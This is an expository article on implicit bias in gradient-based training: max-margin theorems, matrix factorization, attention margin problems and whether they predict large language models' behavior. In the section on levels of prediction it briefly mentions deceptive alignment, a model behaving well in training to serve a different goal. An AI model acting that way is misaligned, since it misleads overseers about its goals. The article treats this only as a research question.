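# Whether implicit-bias theory can predict the behavior of large trained models

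## Implicit bias and what it would mean to predict a trained model

In machine learning, implicit bias is the tendency of a training procedure to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well, even though nothing in the training objective favors them. Many papers call this implicit regularization. It is unrelated to the unconscious prejudice that psychologists call implicit bias. A modern neural network has millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and a vast range of settings of those numbers would score the same on the training data but give different answers on other inputs. Predicting which setting training will reach would therefore reveal something about how the trained model behaves on inputs nobody has tried. Researchers disagree about how far existing theory allows such predictions for large models, particularly language models.

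### Weights, loss and generalization

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. It turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output through layers of multiplication, addition and simple nonlinear operations. The loss is a number that measures how poorly the outputs match the targets in the training data. When the target is a quantity, the loss is often the squared difference between the output and the target.

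Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. The gradient lists, for every weight, how steeply the loss rises as that weight grows. Gradient descent begins at some starting values, the initialization, and repeatedly moves all the weights a short way against the gradient:

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for all the weights together, L for the loss and η for the step size, or learning rate. In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples, and the procedure is then called stochastic gradient descent. Engineers often replace the plain rule with one that rescales the step separately for each weight. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into steps.

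A network generalizes if it also does well on data it did not train on. Under older learning theory, a model should be no more expressive than the task needs, since a very flexible model can fit the noise in its data along with the pattern. Neural networks often violate this rule. Many are overparameterized, meaning that they have more weights than training examples, and so can usually fit the training data in many different ways. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) explains that most of these solutions would generalize badly, yet gradient-based training tends to find ones that generalize well, even when engineers add no explicit penalty on complexity. This suggests that the training procedure itself is partly responsible for the generalization.

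Inductive bias is a wider term than implicit bias. It covers everything apart from the training data that determines how a model generalizes: the architecture, the initialization, the optimizer and any explicit penalties. A simplicity bias is an inductive bias toward functions that are simple by some stated measure, and much of the later argument depends on whether anyone has stated that measure.

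### An example with two weights

The smallest case that shows implicit bias has two weights and one training example. The model multiplies two inputs by w₁ and w₂ and adds the results. The single training input is (1, 2) and its target is 5, so the model fits the data perfectly whenever

w₁ + 2w₂ = 5.

Infinitely many pairs satisfy this equation, and they form a straight line in the plane of possible weights. If the loss is half the squared error, ½(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)², it is zero everywhere on the line, so it cannot distinguish between these pairs.

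Suppose gradient descent starts from (0, 0) with step size 0.1. The gradient is the current error, w₁ + 2w₂ − 5, multiplied by the training input (1, 2). At the start the error is −5, the gradient is (−5, −10), and the first step moves the weights to (0.5, 1). The error there is −2.5, and the next step moves them to (0.75, 1.5). Each step halves the error, and the weights approach (1, 2). Of all the points on the line, (1, 2) has the smallest Euclidean length, √5, or about 2.24.

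This happens because every gradient is a multiple of (1, 2), so the weights can only move along that direction, which is perpendicular to the line of solutions. Gradient descent therefore ends at the solution closest to its starting point. If it starts at zero, that is also the shortest solution. If it starts at (3, 0), the error is −2, and the path along (1, 2) meets the line at (3.4, 0.8), which is not the shortest solution.

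An optimizer that uses only the sign of each gradient entry, and moves every weight by the same amount, reaches yet another solution. If it starts from (0, 0) and takes smaller steps as the error shrinks, the two weights stay equal and stop where w + 2w = 5, at (5/3, 5/3). This point minimizes the size of the largest weight. If neither weight exceeds m, then w₁ + 2w₂ is at most 3m, so m must be at least 5/3.

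All of these solutions reproduce the training example exactly. They part company on anything new, for instance the input (2, 1):

| Optimizer | Start | End | Output for the input (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (0, 0) | (1, 2) | 4 |
| Gradient descent | (3, 0) | (3.4, 0.8) | 7.6 |
| Equal steps for every weight | (0, 0) | (5/3, 5/3) | 5 |

The correct output depends on the rule that generated the data, which one example cannot determine. An implicit bias helps only when it happens to suit the problem. An engineer who wanted the short solution from any starting point could add a small penalty on w₁² + w₂² to the loss. This is explicit regularization, and with it the run that starts at (3, 0) would end very near (1, 2).

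The closest-to-start rule holds generally for linear models with squared loss. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, give the argument for any number of weights and examples, provided that the data allow more than one solution and that training converges to one of them. The solution reached then does not depend on the step size or the choice of random batches. With some other optimizers, the step size does matter. The paper also reports runs of a version of natural gradient descent that multiplies each weight's step by the weight's current value. The runs used a single training input, again (1, 2), and different step sizes led to different solutions.

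### How developers build a language model

The large models in question have far more than two weights. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes one example in unusual detail, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. Their data and intermediate versions are public.

The first stage is pretraining. Text is broken into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model is trained to assign a higher probability to each token given the ones before it, by maximizing the sum of log P(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) over the text. The Olmo 3 pretraining mix holds about 5.9 trillion tokens. The schedule covers the mix once, though some documents repeat within it, and the run for the larger, 32-billion-weight model stopped at 5.5 trillion tokens. Training that uses each example about once is called single-pass training. Shorter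 phases followed on selected material such as mathematics, code and long documents. For the larger model, pretraining and these phases took about 47 days, and everything afterwards took about nine.

A pretrained model continues text, but it does not reliably follow instructions. In the second stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on prompts paired with good responses. In the third stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the variant that uses human feedback, in which developers first fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of responses and then train the language model to score well on it. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer directly. Recipes differ in the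 details. Olmo 3's reasoning model went through a separate round of preference tuning between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, reports that developers training models for reasoning and agent work often skip that round. Anthropic describes the same broad sequence for Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026: pretraining on large datasets, then substantial post-training (the usual name for the later stages) toward the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution.

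This process differs from the two-weight example in two ways. The larger Olmo 3 model was trained on roughly 170 tokens per weight, so it is not overparameterized in the simple sense. Also, no language model reaches zero pretraining loss, because text is partly unpredictable. "Fitting the data equally well" therefore has to mean reaching the same loss, which need not be zero.

Each later stage also starts where the previous one ended, so pretraining supplies the initialization for fine-tuning. The contrast between starting at (0, 0) and starting at (3, 0) suggests how much an initialization can matter.

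Reinforcement learning makes prediction harder because the model generates its own training data. *What Broke & Why* notes that reinforcement learning cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes. Two models with different habits will therefore train on different attempts, even with identical prompts and scoring. The theory of post-training is also "less developed", according to Ettinger and colleagues, who ran several experiments at each stage just to choose settings such as the learning rate.

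### Three levels of prediction

"Predicting a trained model" can mean different things, and conflating them causes much confusion. A theory might predict the course of training, a mathematical property of the function the network ends up computing, or the network's behavior on unfamiliar inputs, described in the terms people use for one another.

Predictions about the course of training concern quantities that engineers can record as training runs, such as how fast the loss falls, which parts of a task the network learns first, and how the sharpness (the largest curvature of the loss around the current weights) changes. Predictions about the learned function usually concern margin, rank or complexity. The margin is how far a classifier's score for the right answer exceeds its score for the nearest wrong one, relative to the size of the weights. Rank is the number of independent directions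 that a matrix of weights uses. Predictions about behavior concern what the public and most safety researchers care about, such as whether the model is honest or which goal it pursues when its instructions don't cover a situation. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) acknowledges that training may unintentionally leave current models with mistaken beliefs or flawed values. A theory that could predict when this happens would be about behavior, as would an argument about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training because doing so serves a different goal that it holds.

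In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) draw a related distinction between a physics, a biology and a psychology of neural networks. The physics covers the mathematics of training, the biology covers the internal mechanisms of trained networks, and the psychology includes capabilities, personality and goals. They are optimistic about the physics, and they say it is farthest from the psychology.

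A theory that correctly predicts the course of training can still fail to predict the learned function, as the two-weight example shows. With step size 0.1, gradient descent halves the error at every step from both (0, 0) and (3, 0), and the curvature of the loss is the same everywhere in the plane. A theory could therefore predict the speed and sharpness of both runs exactly without predicting whether the output for (2, 1) will be 4 or 7.6. In larger networks, the curvature can also differ while the function stays the same. For example, some units pass positive signals on unchanged and block negative ones. Multiplying such a unit's incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten changes the curvature around the network's weights but not the function the network computes.

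Getting from a mathematical property to behavior is harder still, partly because such properties depend on how the problem is represented. Suppose we record the second input of the example in units twice as large, so that the training input becomes (1, 1). Gradient descent from zero now ends at (2.5, 2.5), which in the old units is the function with weights (2.5, 1.25). The output for the old input (2, 1) is now 6.25 instead of 4. The theorem holds in both cases, but the shortest solution is a different function once the units change. A large network builds the relevant representation during training, and nobody chooses it or fully knows it.

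The other difficulty is translating a bias in the weights into a behavior. To predict honesty from a bias toward small weights, one would need to know whether telling the truth or saying what the grader will approve of takes smaller weights, given the model's architecture and pretraining. Nobody has a formula for either behavior. Simon and colleagues point out that functions with human meaning are hard to describe mathematically, and they invite anyone who doubts this to write down a function that distinguishes cats from dogs by pixel values.

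Researchers can still forecast behavior without a theorem about margins, by training models, observing how they generalize, and extrapolating from the pattern. But the evidence for such a forecast comes from the experiments, and mathematics about something else should not be cited as support for it.

### What makes a prediction good

Four questions help in judging any claim to have predicted a network's behavior. Was the prediction made beforehand? Is it quantitative? Could it have turned out wrong? Does it hold outside the setting it was derived for? These questions overlap with the criteria Simon and colleagues give for a mature theory. They say it should make unambiguous quantitative statements that simple, repeatable measurements can test, and that the conditions under which it breaks down should be explicit.

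The loss of large networks falls along a smooth power law as developers add data, computation and weights. A developer can fit that curve to small training runs and forecast the loss of a bigger one before starting it, which is prediction in the full sense. But no existing theory reliably derives the curve's exponent in advance from the dataset and the architecture across realistic settings, so developers can extrapolate the curve successfully without being able to explain it.

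A quantitative prediction is easier to prove wrong than a qualitative one. Many outcomes on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 would fit the prediction "training ends near where it started", but only one would fit "training ends at (3.4, 0.8)". The weakest claims are those that could hardly have failed, such as "neural networks prefer simple functions" when nobody has fixed the measure of simplicity. The measure could be the size of the weights, the size of the smallest circuit that computes the function, or Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object in a chosen programming language. Simon and colleagues list all of these as open candidates and judge that researchers have characterized the bias precisely only in highly specific settings. A theorist who picks the measure after seeing the trained network can nearly always find one by which the result looks simple.

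The last question is whether a result extends to other settings, and even for linear models it may not. Gradient descent and the equal-steps optimizer both belong to a family called steepest descent, whose members differ in how they measure the length of a step. Gradient descent uses Euclidean length and ends at the solution closest to its start by that measure. The equal-steps optimizer measures a step by its largest entry, and from zero it ends at the solution whose largest entry is smallest. With a single equation, every member of the family ends at the solution closest to its start by its own measure, because the direction of travel never changes. This rule failed when Gunasekar and colleagues tried it with three weights and two equations, using a measure of length that lies between the Euclidean one and the sum of absolute values. The endpoint depended on the step size, and even in the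 limit of infinitely small steps it was not the closest solution. *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow* (2026) also notes that steepest descent does not in general obey such a rule for linear regression.

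## What the theorems on gradient descent assume

The closest-to-start rule concerns squared loss, where some setting of the weights fits the data exactly and training can converge to it. Classifiers and language models usually train on the logistic loss or on cross-entropy, its version for more than two classes, and there may be no weights that minimize these losses. For example, a linear classifier computes w·x (each weight times the matching input, added up) and predicts "positive" or "negative" from the sign. If the label y is +1 or −1, the logistic loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m = y(w·x). The loss falls as m grows but never reaches zero. If the data are separable, some w classifies every example correctly, and each time that w is doubled, the loss on every example falls.

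Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved where gradient descent goes in this case. The weights grow without limit, and their direction approaches the max-margin solution. After t steps the weights are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the shortest vector that gives m ≥ 1 on every training example. (Finding the shortest such vector is the same as finding the direction with the largest margin.) The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset, so the first term eventually swamps the starting values. With squared loss the start helped to determine the endpoint. Here the limiting direction is the same from any start, and for any step size small enough for training to converge.

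### Why the margin grows, and how slowly

The result depends on the tail of the loss. For an example that the model already classifies well, with margin m, the logistic loss is nearly e^(−m), and the example's contribution to the gradient shrinks at the same rate. If two examples of similar length have m = 5 and m = 10, the first contributes about 148 times as much as the second. If the weights double, the margins become 10 and 20, and the ratio rises to about 22,000. As the weights grow, the examples closest to the boundary therefore supply almost the whole gradient, and the weights end up pointing along a positive combination of those examples. For a linear classifier, this condition identifies the max-margin solution. A loss that fell only as a power of m would not have this effect, because doubling the weights would leave the ratio unchanged.

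The direction converges very slowly. The loss falls roughly as 1/t, but the error in direction shrinks only as 1/log t. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss about a thousandfold but only halves the bound on the error, because log t only doubles.

Suppose we train the two-weight model from the previous section on a single input, (1, 2), with a positive label, using gradient descent on the logistic loss with step size 0.1 and starting weights (3, 0). The max-margin direction is (1, 2). After a thousand steps the loss is about 0.002, and the weights point 44 degrees away from that direction. After a million steps the loss is about 0.000002, the weights are near (5.02, 4.05), and the angle is still 25 degrees. These weights give a positive prediction on the new input (1, −1), while the max-margin solution gives a negative one. The trained model's prediction becomes negative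 only after about 130 million steps. A run from (0, 0) would point in the max-margin direction from its first step. The starting point therefore matters a great deal at any realistic stopping time, even though it does not affect the limiting direction.

Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network, a standard design for images, on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset. Between 50 and 4,000 passes through the data, the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003 and the length of the last layer's weights doubled. The loss on held-out images rose from 0.52 to 1.18, yet the error rate on them fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. The theory explains how both can happen: the network makes fewer mistakes as the direction of the weights improves, but each remaining mistake adds more to the loss because the weights are longer. The theorem does not cover this network, so the match is only qualitative.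 Most of the drop in the error rate had come by pass 400, when it was 9.1%.

### Homogeneous networks

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the result beyond linear models. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by a positive number c multiplies its output by a fixed power of c:

Φ(cθ; x) = c^k Φ(θ; x).

Here Φ(θ; x) is the output on input x with weights θ. A network of ReLU units, which replace negative inputs with zero, has this property if it has no bias terms (constants added inside a layer). The power k is the number of layers, so doubling every weight in a three-layer network multiplies the output by eight. Scaling the weights by a positive factor never changes the sign of the output, so only their direction matters for classification, as in the linear case.

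Lyu and Li prove that a smoothed version of the margin never decreases once the loss is low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly. With the exponential loss e^(−m), summed over the examples, this smoothed margin is log(1/loss) divided by the length of the weight vector raised to the power k. The increase can be tiny. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the normalized margin was only about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes through the training data. A schedule that raised the learning rate as the loss fell brought it to about 0.0012, at a training loss below 10^(−800).

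Their proof did not settle whether the direction of the weights converges, and they constructed a smooth homogeneous function on which it circles forever. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, proved that the direction does converge for homogeneous networks built from the usual kinds of layer. For ReLU networks, both proofs concern gradient flow, an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) studies a small ReLU network with constant and growing step sizes, because earlier results for ordinary gradient descent required smooth activation functions.

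The limit in these theorems is a stationary point of the margin problem. It satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum but need not be one, just as the slope is zero at a mountain pass as well as at the top of a hill. For a linear classifier, these conditions guarantee the largest possible margin, but for deeper networks they may not. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, showed that the limit in a two-layer ReLU network may not even be a local maximum, and that on some training data a random start leads to such a point with positive probability. In fully connected linear networks, the limit always has the largest margin.

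This can happen in a network with two hidden units. Let the training inputs (4, 1) and (−4, 1) both have positive labels, and suppose one unit is initially inactive on both. Its gradient is zero, so its weights never change. The other unit has to cover both inputs, and its incoming weights turn toward (0, 1). To output 1 on both inputs this way, the network needs a sum of squared weights of 2. With one unit for each input, about 0.97 would be enough. As training continues, the inactive unit's weights become negligible relative to those of the growing unit. An arbitrarily small contribution from the inactive unit, in the right direction, would then improve the margin, but its gradient remains zero.

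Even when the margin over the weights reaches its maximum, what this implies for the learned function depends on the architecture. Vardi and colleagues describe two linear cases. In a fully connected linear network, the shortest weights give the function whose coefficients have the smallest Euclidean length. In a two-layer diagonal network, where each input coordinate has its own chain of weights, they give the function whose coefficients have the smallest sum of absolute values. With the single training input (1, 2), the first function's coefficients point along (1, 2), while the second's point along (0, 1), so the second function ignores the first coordinate.

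### Networks that are not homogeneous

Most modern networks don't follow the scaling rule. A residual connection, for example, adds a layer's input to its output, and doubling the layer's weights doesn't change the added input. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) covers such cases by assuming only that the departure from exact scaling grows more slowly than the output, so that it becomes negligible at very large weights. Residual connections and bias terms meet this condition, as do GELU and SwiGLU, smoother replacements for ReLU that are common in language models.

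Training must also first reach a loss low enough to outweigh the departure from scaling. After that, the familiar conclusions hold: the margin rises almost steadily, the direction of the weights converges, and, with one further smoothness condition, the limit is a stationary point of a margin problem. For smooth networks, these conclusions also hold for ordinary gradient descent at any fixed step size, although with a larger step, training must first reach a lower loss.

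The theorem does not cover normalization layers or softmax attention. A normalization layer rescales signals to a standard size, and softmax attention turns scores into proportions that add up to one. The outputs of both stay bounded however large the weights become, and the definition has no useful version for that case, though Cai and colleagues expect that it can be generalized. Nearly every large language model relies on both components, so the theorem does not yet apply to these models as a whole, although it covers many of their parts. Separate work analyzes attention directly, but in much simpler models.

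### Matrix factorization

The theorems so far describe the limit in terms of the shortest weights that meet some condition. Work on matrix factorization suggests that such a description does not always exist. The task is to fill in the missing entries of a table of numbers. The model is a product of two matrices, equivalent to a two-layer linear network, and gradient descent fits it to the known entries with squared loss. Many completions fit the known entries equally well.

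According to Soudry and colleagues, Gunasekar and co-workers conjectured in 2017 that when training starts from vanishingly small weights and takes vanishingly small steps, it reaches the matrix completion with the smallest nuclear norm. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix acts along each of its independent directions. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019) reports evidence against this conjecture. When few entries were known, factorized models recovered low-rank matrices better than nuclear-norm minimization did, which suggested a stronger bias toward low rank. The paper proposes analyzing the course of training instead of looking for a norm that training minimizes.

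*Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (2020) gives a case in which, with probability at least one half over the random start, every norm grows toward infinity while the rank comes as close as possible to its minimum. A two-by-two matrix shows how minimizing the norm can conflict with minimizing the rank. Suppose the known entries are 1 and 1 on one diagonal and 0 in one of the other corners. Filling in the missing entry with 0 gives the smallest nuclear norm, 2, and two equal singular values. Filling it in with 100 gives singular values of about 100 and 0.01, so the matrix is nearly rank one. The larger the missing entry, the closer the matrix comes to rank one.

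In the replacement account, rank grows in steps. In a product of two small factors, each factor grows at a rate proportional to the size of the other, so every component of the matrix starts out growing exponentially, and the strongest grows fastest. If two independent components have targets 4 and 1, and all factors start at 0.001, the first component gets close to its target while the second is still below 0.0001. The matrix has effectively rank one until the second component emerges. Stopping training earlier or later can therefore change the rank of the learned matrix.

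The 2020 paper acknowledges that its example does not formally refute the nuclear-norm conjecture, because the conjecture's technical assumptions may not hold there. But the example weakens the broader hope that some norm would explain what training does.

### The assumptions in frontier training

An experiment can't refute a correct proof. If a large network ends up somewhere other than the max-margin solution, it broke one of the theorem's assumptions or training stopped too soon. But an experiment can refute the separate claim that a theorem's conclusion also holds for networks that don't meet its assumptions. That claim is unsupported until someone tests it, and some tests have supported it. Ji and Telgarsky found that margins also stabilized in an image network with residual-style connections and bias terms, years before Cai and colleagues extended the theory to those features.

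The table compares the assumptions with the pretraining of frontier language models, the most capable ones at a given time.

| Assumption | In frontier pretraining | Later theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Separable data, loss approaching zero | Fails | Relaxed for logistic regression |
| Unlimited time | Fails | Partly relaxed for logistic regression |
| No weight decay | Usually fails | Relaxed for homogeneous networks with small decay |
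| Plain gradient descent | Fails | Relaxed for several optimizers, some with a different limit |
| Homogeneous layers | Holds approximately for some layers, fails for softmax attention and normalization | Relaxed for residual connections and smooth units |
| A fixed dataset | Fails | None of those discussed here |

The other assumptions depend on separability, because without it minimizing the loss need not drive the weights to infinity. Long passages rarely repeat word for word, so a large enough network could in principle separate the data by memorizing every next token. A model with 170 training tokens per weight, like the larger Olmo 3, is far too small to do that. For logistic regression, Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression*, worked out how gradient descent behaves on any dataset. If the classes overlap throughout, the loss has a single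 lowest point within the span of the data and gradient descent goes there, so implicit bias has little effect on the result. If only part of the data is separable, the weights settle on the best fit to the overlapping part and keep growing in the max-margin direction for the rest. Fine-tuning on a small dataset for many passes comes closer to separability than pretraining does.

*Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics* (Bao, 2026) partly eases the concern about training time. In simulations, the weights roughly aligned with the max-margin direction much sooner than expected from the logarithmic rate, and Bao proved a version of this result. The guarantee is loose, typically reaching a cosine of only about √γ between the weights and the max-margin direction when inputs have length at most one and the margin is γ. A margin of 0.04 gives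 a cosine of 0.2, or an angle of 78 degrees.

The max-margin limit may not be worth reaching. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studies models with more weights than training examples, trained on noisy labels. With the best stopping time, the model's probabilities approach the true ones as the dataset grows. If training continues toward the max-margin limit, the expected loss on new data grows without bound. Finding the best stopping time requires knowing the true weights, so engineers cannot use this result to decide when to stop. The paper also proves that, at any stopping time, the weights point within 45 degrees of a solution that an explicit penalty on their squared length would give. For a training run of finite length, this penalized solution may predict the weights better than the max-margin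 solution does.

Weight decay is a penalty of this kind, and developers commonly use it when they train language models. It stops the weights from growing forever, so the original theorem no longer applies. *ImpMIA* (2025), a paper on detecting which examples a model trained on, points out that the weights at a stationary point are still a combination of the gradients of individual training examples, as in the max-margin problem. With a fixed amount of decay, though, these weights are generally not a max-margin solution.

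Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, studied smooth homogeneous networks with large initial weights and very small weight decay. They proved that for a long first phase the direction of the weights barely moves, and the network behaves like a linear model built from its gradients at the start. At a time of about (1/λ) log α, where λ is the weight decay and α the scale of the initial weights, the network switches sharply toward a stationary point of the margin problem. They also trained a two-layer ReLU network to add numbers modulo 97 from 40% of the possible pairs. After a million steps it was perfect on those pairs but close to guessing on the others, and after about ten million it was perfect on both. On other data the order reverses, and a model that generalizes perfectly suddenly gets worse. The early and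 late solutions both fit the training data, so predicting the model's behavior requires knowing when training stops.

*Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) summarizes results showing that, for linear classifiers, random batches and momentum (which carries over part of each previous step) don't change the limit of gradient descent. In those results, Adam, a standard optimizer for language models, instead favors solutions with a large margin measured against the largest single weight. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) extends margin results to deeper models trained with Adam and with Muon, a newer optimizer.

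A fixed dataset is the hardest assumption to give up, because the examples closest to the decision boundary can dominate the gradient only if training keeps returning to them. Even the theorems on random batches assume repeated draws from one finite set. Single-pass training rarely returns to an example, and reinforcement learning keeps producing new ones. Theorems that relax the other assumptions do so separately. Cai and colleagues allow residual connections but still need separable data, unlimited training time and no weight decay. Lyu, Jin and colleagues allow weight decay but still need homogeneous layers and data that the network can separate.

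## Max-margin results for attention and next-token prediction

The theorems on homogeneous networks do not cover softmax attention, the component through which a language model combines information from different tokens. Since 2023 theorists have analyzed attention on its own, usually in a single-layer model, and have found that a max-margin problem describes its training too. The margin in this problem is the gap between one token's attention score and the scores of the other tokens, rather than a gap between the scores of labels. Related work addresses the fact that in language, unlike in ordinary classification, the same context can have several correct continuations.

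### Attention as a weighted choice among tokens

An attention layer receives each token as a vector of numbers. To update one token, it computes a query from that token's vector and a key from the vector of every token it may look at. The dot product of the query with a token's key is that token's attention logit, a_t. The softmax function turns the logits into weights that add up to one,

s_t = e^(a_t) / Σ_j e^(a_j),

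and the layer uses these weights to average a third set of vectors, the values. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the logits are five times as large, the first token gets more than 99% of the weight. Moderate logits therefore blend the tokens, and large ones come close to picking a single token.

Let x_t be the vector of token t and z the vector of the token that the layer is updating. Then a_t = x_tᵀWz, where W = KQᵀ combines the key matrix K and the query matrix Q. Theorists often train W directly as one matrix because the mathematics is easier. In language models, K and Q are trained separately, and this changes which solution training tends to reach.

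### The attention margin problem

Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism*, studied a classifier that takes an attention-weighted average of its input tokens and multiplies it by a fixed vector v. Each input has a label y of +1 or −1. They score each token x_t by y(v·x_t), the margin the classifier would have if all the attention went to that token, and call the highest-scoring token in an input optimal. The token is optimal only with respect to v and the training label, and a person reading the input might consider a different one more relevant.

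Because the output is a weighted average, the loss is lowest when the optimal token has all the weight. Softmax never quite gets there, so larger attention weights keep lowering the loss and training drives them toward infinity. The candidate for their limiting direction is the solution of a new margin problem. Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Support Vector Machines*, state it for the matrix W:

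minimize ‖W‖_F subject to (x_opt − x_t)ᵀWz ≥ 1

for every other token t in every training input. The Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In words, the solution is the smallest matrix that gives the optimal token in each input a logit at least 1 above every other token's.

This resembles the max-margin theorem for linear classifiers, but the exponential tail comes from softmax rather than the loss. The first paper's result holds for any smooth, decreasing loss with a bounded slope, even a linear one, and the loss does not have to approach zero. The tokens must be separable, meaning that some W satisfies all the constraints. The second paper proves that such a W exists for almost every dataset if the dimension of the token vectors is at least the number of training inputs and at least the number of competing tokens in each input.

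Gradient descent does not always find the optimal tokens. Suppose an input has three tokens with keys −1, 0 and 1 and scores 1, 0 and 0.5, and the only trainable number is a query p. The logits are then −p, 0 and p. If p starts at 0.5, small gradient steps move it toward minus infinity, and all the attention goes to the first token, which is optimal. If p starts at 1.5, they move it toward plus infinity, and all the attention goes to the third token. The boundary between the two outcomes is near p = 1. Starting from 1.5 leads to the third token because the first has only about 4% of the attention there, so it barely affects the gradient, and shifting weight from the middle token to the third lowers the loss.

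The third token is locally optimal, meaning that it scores higher than all its neighbors. A token's neighbors are the tokens whose logits end up exactly 1 below its own when the margin problem is solved with that token as the choice. Tarzanagh and co-workers prove that gradient descent with a suitable start converges to the max-margin direction for a set of locally optimal tokens, which is called local convergence. Global convergence means reaching the direction for the truly optimal tokens from any start. Their first paper proves this for gradient descent only when there is a single training input and all tokens except the optimal one have equal scores. The second paper gives geometric conditions under which it also holds for larger datasets. In its simulations, global convergence was more likely when token vectors had more entries.

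The regularization path is the sequence of solutions found by minimizing the loss among all weights of length at most R, as R grows. The direction of these solutions approaches the global max-margin solution whenever each input has a single best token. Theorists often use the path as a stand-in for gradient descent, but the two can differ. In the example with three tokens, the path leads to the first token, while gradient descent from p = 1.5 never reaches it.

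### One combined matrix or two separate ones

The margin problem minimizes the Frobenius norm of W when the model trains W directly. When K and Q are separate, the corresponding problem minimizes ½(‖K‖_F² + ‖Q‖_F²) under the same constraints. If K and Q are wide enough to allow any W, the smallest value of this sum for a given W is its nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values. This is because, for single numbers with w = kq, ½(k² + q²) is at least |w| and equals |w| when k and q have the same size, and the same holds for each singular value of a matrix. Compared with the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, the nuclear norm favors having few large singular values, and so a low rank.

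Minimizing the two norms can lead to different attention on an input not seen in training. Suppose W is a 2 × 2 matrix, and the training inputs require W₁₁, W₁₂ and W₂₁ each to be at least 1 but don't constrain W₂₂. Minimizing the Frobenius norm sets W₂₂ to 0, while minimizing the nuclear norm sets it to 1, which makes all four entries equal. The singular values are then 2 and 0, compared with about 1.62 and 0.62 when W₂₂ = 0. If a new input has two tokens whose logits differ by W₂₂, the first model splits its attention evenly between them, while the second gives one a logit higher by the full margin of 1.

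For separate matrices, Tarzanagh and colleagues prove that the regularization path approaches the nuclear-norm solution. They caution that gradient descent may reach only a stationary point of the margin problem, although in their simulations it moved toward the global minimum. According to *Optimizing Attention with Mirror Descent* (Julistiono, Tarzanagh and Azizan, 2024), Sheen and co-workers later extended the nuclear-norm result to gradient flow. These results are consistent with the evidence against the nuclear norm in matrix factorization, because that evidence concerned squared loss, which ties the known entries to exact values. In the attention problem, the constraints are inequalities, and larger weights always lower the loss further.

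### Other optimizers and the speed of convergence

Julistiono and co-workers also changed the optimizer to mirror descent, which applies each gradient step to a transformed copy of the weights and then transforms the result back. Their transform replaces each entry w with sign(w)|w|^(p−1) for a fixed p above 1, and p = 2 gives ordinary gradient descent. From a suitable start, the weights converge in direction to the solution of the attention margin problem that minimizes the sum of |w|^p over all entries. If the only constraint were w₁ + 2w₂ ≥ 1, the ratio w₁:w₂ would be 1:4 for p = 1.5, 1:2 for p = 2 and about 1:1.4 for p = 3. All three solutions attend to the same token on the training data, but they can differ on new inputs.

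The speed of convergence depends heavily on the assumptions. In *Implicit Bias and Fast Convergence Rates for Self-attention*, Vasudeva, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2024) obtained global convergence at a much faster rate than the 1/log t of linear classifiers. They used normalized gradient descent, which divides the gradient by its length so that steps do not shrink as the loss flattens. The cosine of the angle between W and the max-margin direction falls short of one by at most a constant times t^(−3/4), so going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the bound about 178-fold.

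These guarantees require a fixed v, a small initial W, equal scores for all non-optimal tokens and nearly orthogonal token vectors. The last requirement is severe. In the paper's example of suitable data, with n inputs of T tokens each, each token vector needs roughly n²T² entries. Ignoring constants, a thousand inputs of a hundred tokens would need vectors with ten billion entries. The condition is sufficient, so fast convergence might happen without it, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

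When v trains together with W, the bound Vasudeva and colleagues prove is again of order 1/log t, because the proof needs step sizes that shrink over time. Julistiono and colleagues prove a rate for ordinary gradient descent and mirror descent without assuming near-orthogonality, but this rate is also slow (an inverse power of log t) and applies only to locally optimal tokens.

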